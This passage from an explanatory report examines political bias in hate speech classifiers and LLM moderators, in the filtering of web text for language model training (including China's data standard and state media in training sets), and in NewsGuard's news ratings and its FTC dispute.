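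Even then, the test does not show what the right score is. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race or gender. Neither sentence is hate speech by that definition, and OpenAI could have closed the gap Rozado found either by flagging insults to both parties or by ignoring them all.

Short invented sentences also lack the context of real posts. *Lost in Moderation* found that the effect of swapping a name varied more in sentences from a real dataset than in artificial ones, because the surrounding words interacted with the name. An average gap measured on templates may therefore be a poor guide to how a classifier scores a long, sarcastic post about a tax bill.

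### Classifiers built to take sides

Researchers can also study political bias by creating it on purpose and seeing what changes. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) built a left-wing, a right-wing and a politically neutral dataset, trained classifiers on each, and found that political bias in the data made the classifiers worse at detecting hate speech.

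Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave four copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, extra training on political text. One copy was trained on left-leaning news, one on right-leaning news, one on left-leaning Reddit posts and one on right-leaning Reddit posts. The researchers then trained every copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech, so any difference between the finished classifiers had to come from the extra training.

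Overall performance barely changed. On one of the two hate speech datasets, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on acceptable text) stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%. Differences appeared when the researchers broke the results down by target. On hate speech against Black people, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit copy did best, at 86.9, and the left-leaning Reddit copy did worst, at 85.1. Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models were better at detecting hate against minorities and right-leaning ones at detecting hate against dominant groups. Their figures broadly support this, but many of the differences are only a point or two, and the right-leaning Reddit copy was the worst of the four at detecting hate against men.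 Combining models with different leanings raised balanced accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any single model achieved.

Today an operator can get a political slant much more easily, by asking for it in the prompt. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues studied this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), as part of a team led by the data scientist Gianluca Demartini. The University of Queensland announced the study in April 2026 in *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation*.

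The team started with 200,000 machine-written descriptions of imaginary people, or personas. They had six open models play each persona while answering the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis. For each model, they then picked 400 personas with extreme positions and asked the model to judge hateful material in character. Three of the models handled only text, and the other three could also judge memes.

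Because the questionnaire determined a persona's politics, the description could have little to do with politics. One of the paper's examples of the libertarian left is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

On general hate speech, personas hardly affected accuracy, but they did affect how readily a model labeled texts hateful. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the six models, flagged 31.5% of texts when it was given authoritarian right-wing personas and 36.7% when it was given libertarian left-wing ones. It caught 74% of the hate speech with the right-wing personas and 84% with the left-wing ones, but about half of its flags were wrong in both cases.

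The clearest partisan effect appeared in tests on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Human annotators had labelled all the posts hateful, so a model that always agreed with them would flag 100%. The table shows the share each model flagged while playing personas from the far economic left or right.

| Model | Attacks on Democrats: left personas | Right personas | Attacks on Republicans: left personas | Right personas |
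|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.8% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.9% | 49.0% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With the two larger models, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive to attacks on their own side. The smallest model did not show this pattern, because its left-wing personas flagged more content of every kind. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the defensive pattern grows with model size, but acknowledge that this is hard to establish by comparing models from different families.

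The same team had found a much smaller political effect in an earlier experiment. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) had one small model judge memes as 60 personas. On the main set of memes, personas from the same political quadrant agreed with each other only slightly more than personas from different quadrants did (a kappa of 0.863 against 0.851). On the political Reddit posts, the figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 0.583 and 0.414. A persona's politics seem to matter most when the material is political, which is also where a moderation system is most likely to be accused of bias.

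The Queensland result does not show that ordinary moderation models are partisan, because the prompt told each model that its analysis must reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level", and the models followed that instruction. The comparison of political posts has no figures for a model without a persona, so it cannot show which way a model leans by default. It also cannot show whether either persona would suppress legitimate criticism, because every post in the set was already labelled hateful. The practical risk is that whoever writes the prompt can make a filter partisan and still report almost the same overall accuracy.

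### Why unequal flag rates do not prove bias

The number of posts a filter flags from each political side cannot by itself show that the filter is biased. Outside research, however, people usually argue about bias using these counts. If a platform or dataset builder flags far more posts from one side, that side concludes that the filter is against it.

Imagine 1,000 posts from supporters of one party, of which 10% are toxic, and 1,000 from supporters of another, of which 20% are toxic. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts in each set and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

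| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 100 | 200 |
| Toxic posts caught | 80 | 160 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 45 | 40 |
| Total flagged | 125 | 200 |

The second party gets 60% more flags, although the classifier's error rates are the same for both. But a flag is more likely to be wrong for the first party, where 45 of the 125 flags (36%) are mistakes, compared with 20% for the second party.

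Equal flag rates would not prove fairness either. Suppose the operator, under political pressure, adjusted the classifier to flag only 125 posts from the second set too. If it still flagged 40 acceptable posts by mistake, it would catch 85 of the 200 toxic ones, or about 43%, and people reading the second party's posts would see much more abuse than before.

The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but the conclusion depends on 20% of the second party's posts really being toxic. That figure comes from annotators, whose labels vary somewhat with their politics. A supporter of the second party could reply that half of the 200 posts labeled toxic are merely opinions that the annotators found offensive. If so, and if the classifier caught both halves equally often, only 80 of its 200 flags are correct. The other 120 fell on the party's 900 acceptable posts, so the false positive rate is 13.3%,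 compared with 5% for the first party, even though the classifier and the posts are the same.

Real posts produce disagreements like this. *Qualitative analysis*, part of a postgraduate student project on hate speech labels, describes a post complaining that young white people have been brainwashed into believing that whites invented evil. Every human annotator called it normal, while the chatbots Claude and Grok both called it hate speech against white people. Neither chatbot flagged a second post, which defended anti-feminist beliefs, but two human annotators called it offensive and a third called it hate speech. Two posts can't show how common such disagreements are, but anyone counting how many conservative posts are "truly" toxic has to decide cases like these.

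### Do left and right post toxic content at different rates?

Most of the gaps researchers have measured are much smaller than the example's 10% against 20%. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found toxicity in 21.4% of right-leaning posts, 18.9% of left-leaning ones and 4.0% of neutral ones. The left-right gap was among the largest on immigration and fairly small on the economy. At rates like these, the classifier from the example would flag about 210 of every 1,000 right-leaning posts and 190 of every 1,000 left-leaning ones. A difference of this size could not explain why a platform flagged one side twice as often.

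In *F\*\*\* You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) studied 261,501 posts on X from the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 2.4 million replies. Republican posts scored higher for toxicity, but the difference was tiny. In random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic post, the Republican post scored higher only 1.4 percentage points more often than the Democratic post did.

Replies to Democratic posts were more toxic than replies to Republican posts, which the researchers attribute mainly to who was replying. People of both parties were ruder to opponents than to allies. Democrats replying to Republicans had a slightly higher median score (0.263) than Republicans replying to Democrats (0.237), but Republicans wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote only 29% of the replies to Republican ones. A filter applied to replies could therefore flag many more Republicans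 than Democrats even if Republicans were no ruder to opponents than Democrats were. If the filter was also stricter about insults to Democrats, as Rozado's was, that strictness would affect a larger number of people.

According to Singh and colleagues, a 2024 study by Max Falkenberg and colleagues of political conversation in nine countries found no consistent difference in how much toxicity the left and the right produced. It did find that exchanges between opposing camps were consistently more toxic than exchanges within a camp.

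In *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) reached a similar conclusion about individual Americans. They collected 89.6 million tweets that 43,151 accounts posted in 2022, and estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed. A user's place on the left-right spectrum was only weakly related to how toxic their tweets were. The best predictor was the toxicity of the accounts they interacted with. Users who engaged with a wider range of political views also tended to be more toxic.

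A researcher's sampling method can also create a difference between parties. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked survey answers to people's posts and found that those who were more interested in politics and knew more about it were more hostile. Hostile users also posted more often. A party with a few very active, angry supporters could look toxic in a sample of posts but ordinary in a sample of people.

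Most of these comparisons also rely on toxicity classifiers, the kind of tool whose fairness is in question. Singh and colleagues scored posts with Perspective. Hanley and Durumeric built their own classifier but adopted Perspective's definition of toxicity. If Perspective scored one party's favourite phrases too high, Singh and colleagues would have recorded the error as a difference in behaviour.

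Researchers increasingly use models to label political side too, and those labels have a related problem. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared Reddit comments about the Israel-Hamas war and found higher average toxicity scores on the pro-Palestinian side, though the difference depended heavily on the topic. The study corrects its estimates for comments that its model assigned to the wrong side, but the correction assumes that these mistakes are unrelated to toxicity. The study warns that this may be false, because very toxic or sarcastic comments may be the hardest to classify.

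## Filters that exclude web pages from training data

Developers use tools like the ones that hide forum comments to decide which web pages a language model will learn from. People can often notice when a forum has wrongly hidden their comment, but nobody tells the author of an excluded page, or the people who later use the model, that the page was left out.

### From a web crawl to a training set

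Most developers begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation updates roughly every month. Software strips the menus and code from each page and guesses the language of the remaining text. The developer then applies a series of filters. *FLUX* (2026), which introduces a new set, describes the core design of existing sets as largely the same.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the builders of OSCAR, a multilingual dataset, used a website blocklist to identify adult pages. The blocklist has about 3.7 million entries and covers several social networks, because their users can post adult material. It belongs to a collection that schools use to control internet access. Entries in the collection come from people and automated searches, and one person, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

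Word blocklists and toxicity classifiers filter pages by their text. Simpler rules filter only by form, for example by dropping pages that are very short or repetitive.

The last common tool is a "quality" classifier. In the original version, the developer chooses reference text, such as Wikipedia and published books, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from random web pages. A new page gets a high score if it resembles the reference text. In a newer version, a large language model grades a sample of pages following the developer's instructions, and a smaller, cheaper classifier learns to imitate the grades. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, calibrated these instructions so that gambling and adult pages always got 0, while advertisements and property listings stayed below 3.

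A word blocklist or a toxicity classifier could remove the jail report from the first section, but the report would be more likely to pass the other filters. Website blocklists are unlikely to include a regional newspaper, and a quality classifier would probably score the report highly because it reads like other professional news.

### What one word list removed

Google researchers made the dataset C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They removed every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's makers wrote it to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs.

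In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8%, but those documents held 21% of the text. On average, they were more than three times as long as the documents that remained. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, so the rule is especially likely to remove detailed articles like the jail report.

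Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 topics. Only 31% fell under mainly sexual topics. The other topics included science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to drop pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

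Dodge and colleagues also used software to guess each document's dialect. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures do not prove that the list wrongly removed pages in some dialects more often than in others, because the study did not measure how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless. The dialect software was trained on tweets and may be less accurate on web pages, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the nearly sevenfold gap between African American English and White-aligned English.

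African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished C4 dataset, but the word list was not the main reason. Judging by the published rates, the share would still have been about 0.11% without the list.

### Whose writing resembles the reference text

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality filter using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Reddit's users indirectly helped decide which web pages counted as good text, because a page qualified if a post linking to it got at least three upvotes. In 2016, 43% of Reddit's users were liberal and 19% conservative. In an open copy of the collection of pages chosen through Reddit, the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* supplied the most pages, though the *Daily Mail*, a right-leaning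 British newspaper, was also in the top ten.

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. A cheerful interview with a graduating student scored 0.001 out of 1, while an article about the football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertisement scored 0.99. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values, for example, raised a school's average score by one percentage point, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

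When the researchers added voting to the analysis, schools in counties where the Republican share of the 2016 vote was ten points higher scored about 1.1 percentage points lower. The effects of home values and rural location were then no longer statistically significant. Gururangan and colleagues think wealth and geography explain differences in pupils' writing better than parents' politics do, but the factors are too closely linked to separate their effects with this data. A conservative critic could fairly cite the figure as evidence that the filter disadvantages Republican areas. It does not show that the filter penalizes conservative opinions, because the researchers did not measure the opinions in the articles.

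The filter also couldn't tell accurate outlets from inaccurate ones. Articles from news sites with high and low ratings for factual reporting got similar quality scores, and a false story that Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. The scores roughly measured how much a text sounded like an encyclopedia or a newspaper, and false news often sounds like one.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the question from schools to 10.3 million websites, using the "about" pages on which owners describe themselves. The researchers reproduced ten published filters and found that some quality classifiers in effect selected pages by topic. Even simple rules about length, repetition and symbols had uneven effects. Google DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model removed 47% of sampled pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Among individuals,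 jewellery designers lost 42% of their pages and counsellors 16%. Many of the pages filtered out were product listings or had consisted mostly of pictures, so a model that learns only from text may not have lost much.

Geography mattered less under the Gopher rules, which removed 26% of pages from North America and 31% from East Asia. But Lucy and colleagues also found that language detectors could miss English pages from countries where English is not the main language, partly because the software treats each page as being in only one language.

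### What filtering gains and costs

Developers filter web pages because raw web text is full of advertising, repetition and abuse, and models need less text to learn from when its quality is higher. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites one widely used filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on it correctly answered 64% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was 6.6 percentage points more than an earlier open model, MAP-Neo, while using 40% less computing. Giving up this improvement to include more kinds of writing would make a model worse for most of its users, including many whose writing the filter removes.

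Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of filtering by training 28 models of the same design on differently chosen data. For the toxicity tests, they scored the documents in C4 with Jigsaw's Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. The table compares each model with one trained on a copy of C4 without the word list or the toxicity filter applied.

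| Threshold | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Stricter filtering made models less abusive, but also worse at recognising abuse and at answering questions unrelated to it. Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have answered those questions less well simply because they had less text to learn from. Both declines were small until the strictest threshold, where models became noticeably worse at spotting toxic text, which matters to a company that wants to use a model as a moderator.

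In the same test, C4's word list removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output by 25.6%. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, achieved almost the same reduction by removing 14%. A developer who wants less abusive output therefore has little reason to use the word list, except that it takes little compute and is easy to inspect.

Filtering for quality by removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5% on average but increased toxic output by 7.3%. The researchers used the quality classifier from two Google models, which favours text that looks like Wikipedia or books, and novels contain plenty of swearing and sex. One filter made these models more useful and another made them less abusive, so the claim that unfiltered text makes models abusive and less useful is only roughly true.

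These results are limited because the models had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. They also used Perspective both to remove text from the training data and to measure toxic output. Some of the improvement may therefore show only that the models produced less of the kind of text that Perspective flags, whether or not readers would have objected to that text.

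Researchers who studied the C4 dataset have drawn opposite conclusions about filtering. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word blocklists on web text at all. According to Longpre and colleagues, Luccioni and Viviano found so much hate speech and sexual material left in C4 after filtering that they called for stronger filters. Both can be right, since a word blocklist can miss hatred expressed in polite language and also remove medical pages.

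### What developers disclose

Outsiders can learn most from developers who publish their datasets. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents that each step removed. Simple rules removed 76% of the pool, but the filter on web addresses accounted for only 0.9 percentage points of that. The filter's banned words come from two earlier datasets, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. Reusing word lists saves work, but one team's choices can then affect many other teams' models.

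*Apertus* (2025), a paper on a Swiss model, published toxicity classifiers for nine languages and listed the datasets that were not filtered with them. Two of these are collections of educational pages, which the paper treats as already filtered because a classifier had selected the pages for educational value. *MixtureVitae* (2025) instead starts with a list of sources to include. The list favours government and international bodies, along with sites whose licences allow copying, mainly to reduce legal risk. Official accounts of events are likely to make up a larger share of such a dataset than of the web.

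Some developers now use classifiers to make judgments that people find difficult. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes scoring every web document on factual accuracy, safety and several other qualities, and adding a separate classifier for "sensitive content". Publishing such a classifier's instructions or training examples would tell readers much more than naming it does.

Companies that sell the leading models disclose less about their filters. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many prominent developers did not document their filtering, and that those who did rarely explained why they chose a filter or what effect it had. Lucy and colleagues could test only filters described well enough to copy, which ruled out OpenAI's more recent ones. In 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, still had to treat the exact make-up of commercial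 training data as unknown. The audits of C4 and GPT-3's filter are evidence of how such filters can fail, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the filters behind today's best-known chatbots fail in the same way.

### China's 5% rule

The Chinese state limits how much "illegal and unhealthy" content a source of AI training data may contain, under national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. Before collecting data from a source, a company that offers a generative AI service must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content falls into the prohibited category, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, the company must take another sample and apply the same limit. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,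 provides an English translation of the standard.

The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content in four groups:

- Eight violate "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting ethnic hatred, obscenity, and spreading false and harmful information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age.
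- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven violate other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.

Many of these would appear in any country's list, but the political ones would not. In its note on a draft companion standard for training data, CSET observes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Judging whole sources magnifies the effect. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles and a censor would object to 60 of them for criticising the government. That is over the limit of one in twenty, so the company can't train a model on any of the 1,000, including the sports coverage. If the censor objected to only 40, the company could use the site but would have to filter out those 40.

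The company must filter all its data and does the checking itself. The recommended method is to examine at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be acceptable, and to check at least 10% of the data by software, of which 98% must be acceptable. The recommended keyword library has at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it weekly. Assessors then review at least a tenth of the company's records on its sources. Under an earlier official document, which ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in English, companies submit their own safety assessments when they register a service with the authorities. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the organisations that drafted the new standard.

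CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. The standard is public, so anyone can read its limit and categories, but not how an inspector would decide that an article harms the national image.

### Censored and state-written text in finished models

These rules matter to more than publishers because controlling the sources changes how models behave. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), an early test of this effect, compared Baidu Baike, whose staff review every edit before publication, with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which publishes edits immediately and which China blocks. Yang and Roberts used each encyclopedia to train word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it. The two sets of embeddings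 associated different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action, and with figures and events in Chinese history.

Yang and Roberts also explain why a developer with no political motive might choose the censored encyclopedia. Blocking Wikipedia reduced its audience and helped Baidu Baike grow much larger, and embeddings trained on Baidu Baike do better on some standard tests. A developer who selects data by test scores alone could import the censorship without noticing.

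Word embeddings are much simpler than chatbots. For evidence about chatbots, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large open dataset built from Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and another 198,872 from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping, then looked for long matching passages in the dataset. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, up to 24% matched.

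The researchers then continued training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents. When asked in Chinese, a version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original in almost 80% of cases. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. This experiment is the best evidence that the text itself causes the change. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text and the new articles came at the end of its training.

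Commercial models show the pattern this explanation predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, after translation into one language, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries that each have a largely separate language, models also gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language where the press was less free. That comparison is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive on its own.

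Most of those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later gave newer models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and they completed the phrases substantially more often than the older models had. The newer models also completed more phrases from ordinary web pages, so the increase may reflect better memory in general rather than a larger share of state media in their training data.

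Scripted news is polite and formally written, so the usual toxicity and quality classifiers are unlikely to reject it. A website blocklist would also miss most of it, because only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. The rest had been copied elsewhere.

The Latvian company Tilde excluded Russian state propaganda from its training data by website and by topic, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains. For websites, the paper cites decisions by Latvia's media regulator. For topics, it argues that Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so what remains online reflects legal pressure more than public opinion. The argument is reasonable, but a topic filter cannot distinguish Russians who repeat the official view out of fear from those who believe it, and it may remove text by both. Critics can at least dispute Tilde's reasons because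 the company published them.

### Filtering after training

A developer could instead train on nearly everything and control what the finished model says. Longpre and colleagues lean towards this approach for toxicity, suggesting that developers worry less about toxic output during the first stage of training and more about keeping the model's ability to recognise toxic text. Further training on examples of good answers, and on people's preferences between answers, has reduced toxic output in several studies. Longpre and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding by Welbl and colleagues that applying a toxicity classifier to a model's output worked better than filtering its training data.

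Output filtering of this kind still produces unequal errors. The same review cites Xu and colleagues, who found that it left models worst at predicting text from underrepresented communities. A classifier that wrongly flags a dialect in training data will probably also flag it in a chatbot's answers.

Slant is harder than abuse to correct after a model has learned it. Waight and colleagues trained their Llama models on the Chinese articles and then gave them ordinary follow-up training in English, but the models still gave favourable answers. The commercial models they tested had been through far more follow-up training and still answered differently in Chinese and English. A company that knew about this difference could probably train it away, but it would first have to decide what counts as a fair answer about China's government. Deciding what counts as an insult is easier, because most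 people agree on at least the clear cases.

Filtering later does let different users have different filters. The children's homework helper and the lawyers' research tool described earlier could share one model but block different things, and either company could change its threshold in an afternoon. Even if the developer removed the jail report before training, the lawyers' tool can still find it by searching, as long as the search system has kept it.

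## NewsGuard's ratings and the US Federal Trade Commission

A search system may keep the jail report but rank it low or ignore it because of someone's opinion of the whole newspaper. NewsGuard, which the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, sells ratings of news outlets. Since May 2025 it has been in a dispute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. The FTC's chairman thinks the ratings help deprive conservative media of advertising, while NewsGuard thinks the government is punishing it for its opinions.

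### How an outlet gets its score

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria worth 100 points in total. An outlet gets all of a criterion's points if it passes and none if it fails.

| Criterion | Points | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Promoting conspiracy theories that abundant evidence contradicts |
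| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Regularly quoting false claims without noting that they are false |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | Publishing no corrections for a year |
| Handles news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Advancing an undisclosed viewpoint through one-sided choice of stories |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Frequently running headlines that do not match the article |
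| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Naming the owner only in a copyright notice |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Marking paid content "From Our Partners" |
| Says who is in charge | 5 | Offering no way to contact an editor |
| Names its writers | 5 | Using only first names or initials |

A NewsGuard analyst with journalistic training reviews each site and writes a "Nutrition Label" explaining each decision. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the outlet for comment and includes any relevant reply in the label. A senior editor and both chief executives review every label before publication. An outlet that still disagrees can send a longer complaint, which NewsGuard publishes and links to the label. NewsGuard does not describe any way to appeal to someone outside the company.

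NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable. It used to mark them with a red icon and the rest with a green one, but according to its *Note to Users*, it now shows the score instead.

The first two criteria, worth 40 points, require much more judgment than the last four, worth 25, which mostly concern facts that anyone can check by looking at the site. An outlet fails the first criterion only if it publishes enough falsehood that a visitor risks being significantly misled "on important topics", and NewsGuard decides how much is enough and which topics are important. NewsGuard also checks factual statements in opinion pieces, but says it does not mark an outlet down for the opinions themselves.

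Pass-fail scoring turns small differences between outlets into large ones. Two sites with nearly the same record of errors can score 22 points apart if one barely passes the first criterion and the other barely fails it. The gap can easily become 40, because failing the first criterion is one of the listed reasons for failing the second. NewsGuard concedes that the method can make scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. Under the corrections rule, the regional newspaper that published the jail report could also lose 12.5 points for going a year without a correction, even if nobody had found a mistake in it.

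### What a score of 20 means

NewsGuard gives the website of Newsmax, a conservative cable news network, a score of 20. Newsmax must have failed the first two criteria. The first is worth 22 points, which is more than the site's total score. The second is worth 18, and no criterion is worth the remaining two points.

Seven combinations of the other criteria add up to 20, such as one of the two 12.5-point criteria plus one of the 7.5-point ones. In all seven, Newsmax fails the criterion on corrections, the one on handling opinion, or both. It also fails at least one of the four transparency criteria, since passing all four would have earned 25.

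A site that failed only the first two criteria, NewsGuard's central judgments about accuracy and sourcing, would lose 40 points and score 60, which is above the unreliable range. Newsmax lost 80 points. Partisanship in those two judgments would not explain the other 40, although some of those points also depend on judgment, for example about whether a news story contains opinion.

### Who uses the ratings

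NewsGuard earns money from readers, who pay $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows scores beside links, and from companies that license its data, including advertisers and their agencies. Outlets do not pay to be rated. Software places most online adverts, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to an industry study that NewsGuard cites, so no advertiser can inspect them all. NewsGuard offers a default "inclusion list" of sites it considers suitable. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) confirms that Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and *National Review* are on the list and Newsmax is not. Newsmax competes with them for advertising, so it has both financial and political reasons to object.

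The labels seem to have had little effect on readers. In 2022, Kevin Aslett and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *Science Advances* in which some participants used NewsGuard's extension. They surveyed 3,337 Americans and had browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks, they could not detect any change, on average, in how much news people got from low-quality sources, and the labels did not correct false beliefs about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who had been reading the most misinformation showed some sign of improvement. The experiment tested the old coloured icons, and readers could still click on links marked red.

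AI companies can use the same data to greater effect because they can act on a score before the user sees anything. Besides its ratings, NewsGuard licenses a catalogue of false claims that software can match against text. A developer could use the ratings to rank search results and the catalogue to stop a chatbot from repeating a known falsehood. Microsoft, an early licensee, used the ratings in its Bing chatbot in 2023. It is hard to tell how much weight today's leading chatbots give to any outside reliability rating.

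In May 2026, NewsGuard's scores appeared beside the sources cited by ChatGPT and Gemini because NewsGuard had upgraded its own browser extension to work on those chatbots' pages (NewsGuard, 2026). OpenAI and Google did not add the scores. Only subscribers to the extension see them. For example, if a subscriber's ChatGPT answer cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, a score of 15 out of 100 now appears next to the link. The extension does not affect which sources the chatbot chooses or what it writes, because it adds the scores after the answer is finished.

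NewsGuard went further in June 2026 by launching its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI. NewsGuard (2026) says that the chatbot answers only from 12,000 sources that the company rates as generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. NewsGuard did not necessarily judge the rest unreliable, since the larger figure includes many sources that are not websites, and some sites, such as satirical ones, get no score. But a source that scores 20 is certainly excluded, so the chatbot cannot use even an accurate report by Newsmax, though it can still repeat an error from a highly rated newspaper.

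Users of NewsGuard AI at least know about the rule and can look up any outlet's score. But the product is hard to reconcile with the principle in NewsGuard's legal filings that people should get information about sources and decide for themselves, because the chatbot, unlike a label, makes that decision in advance. The company has also promised half of the chatbot's revenue to the publishers it cites, so its ratings now determine which publishers can earn money from NewsGuard itself. It also regularly publishes audits of how often other companies' chatbots repeat false claims, including an audit of election answers discussed later, while selling a chatbot that competes with theirs.

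### The charge of bias

Newsmax has campaigned against NewsGuard since 2022. It calls the company left-wing and says that advertising agencies use "biased rating organizations" to censor outlets they dislike. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, tried to measure the bias in 2021. It found that outlets AllSides had classified as left-leaning averaged 93 on NewsGuard's scale, while those classified as right-leaning averaged 66. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. For these critics, a low score matters because it cuts off advertising, which can put a publisher out of business without a ban.

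NewsGuard's critics can point to real mistakes. In 2021, NewsGuard had to correct some of its labels because it had wrongly treated the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory as a debunked or conspiratorial claim. More conservative outlets than liberal ones had taken that idea seriously, so the error affected conservative outlets more.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and there is no liberal or conservative way to publish a correction. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists pairs in which the conservative outlet scores higher: Fox News over MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* over the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* over the *Daily Kos*. Crovitz, one of NewsGuard's two founders, is a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* who wrote conservative opinion columns for many years.

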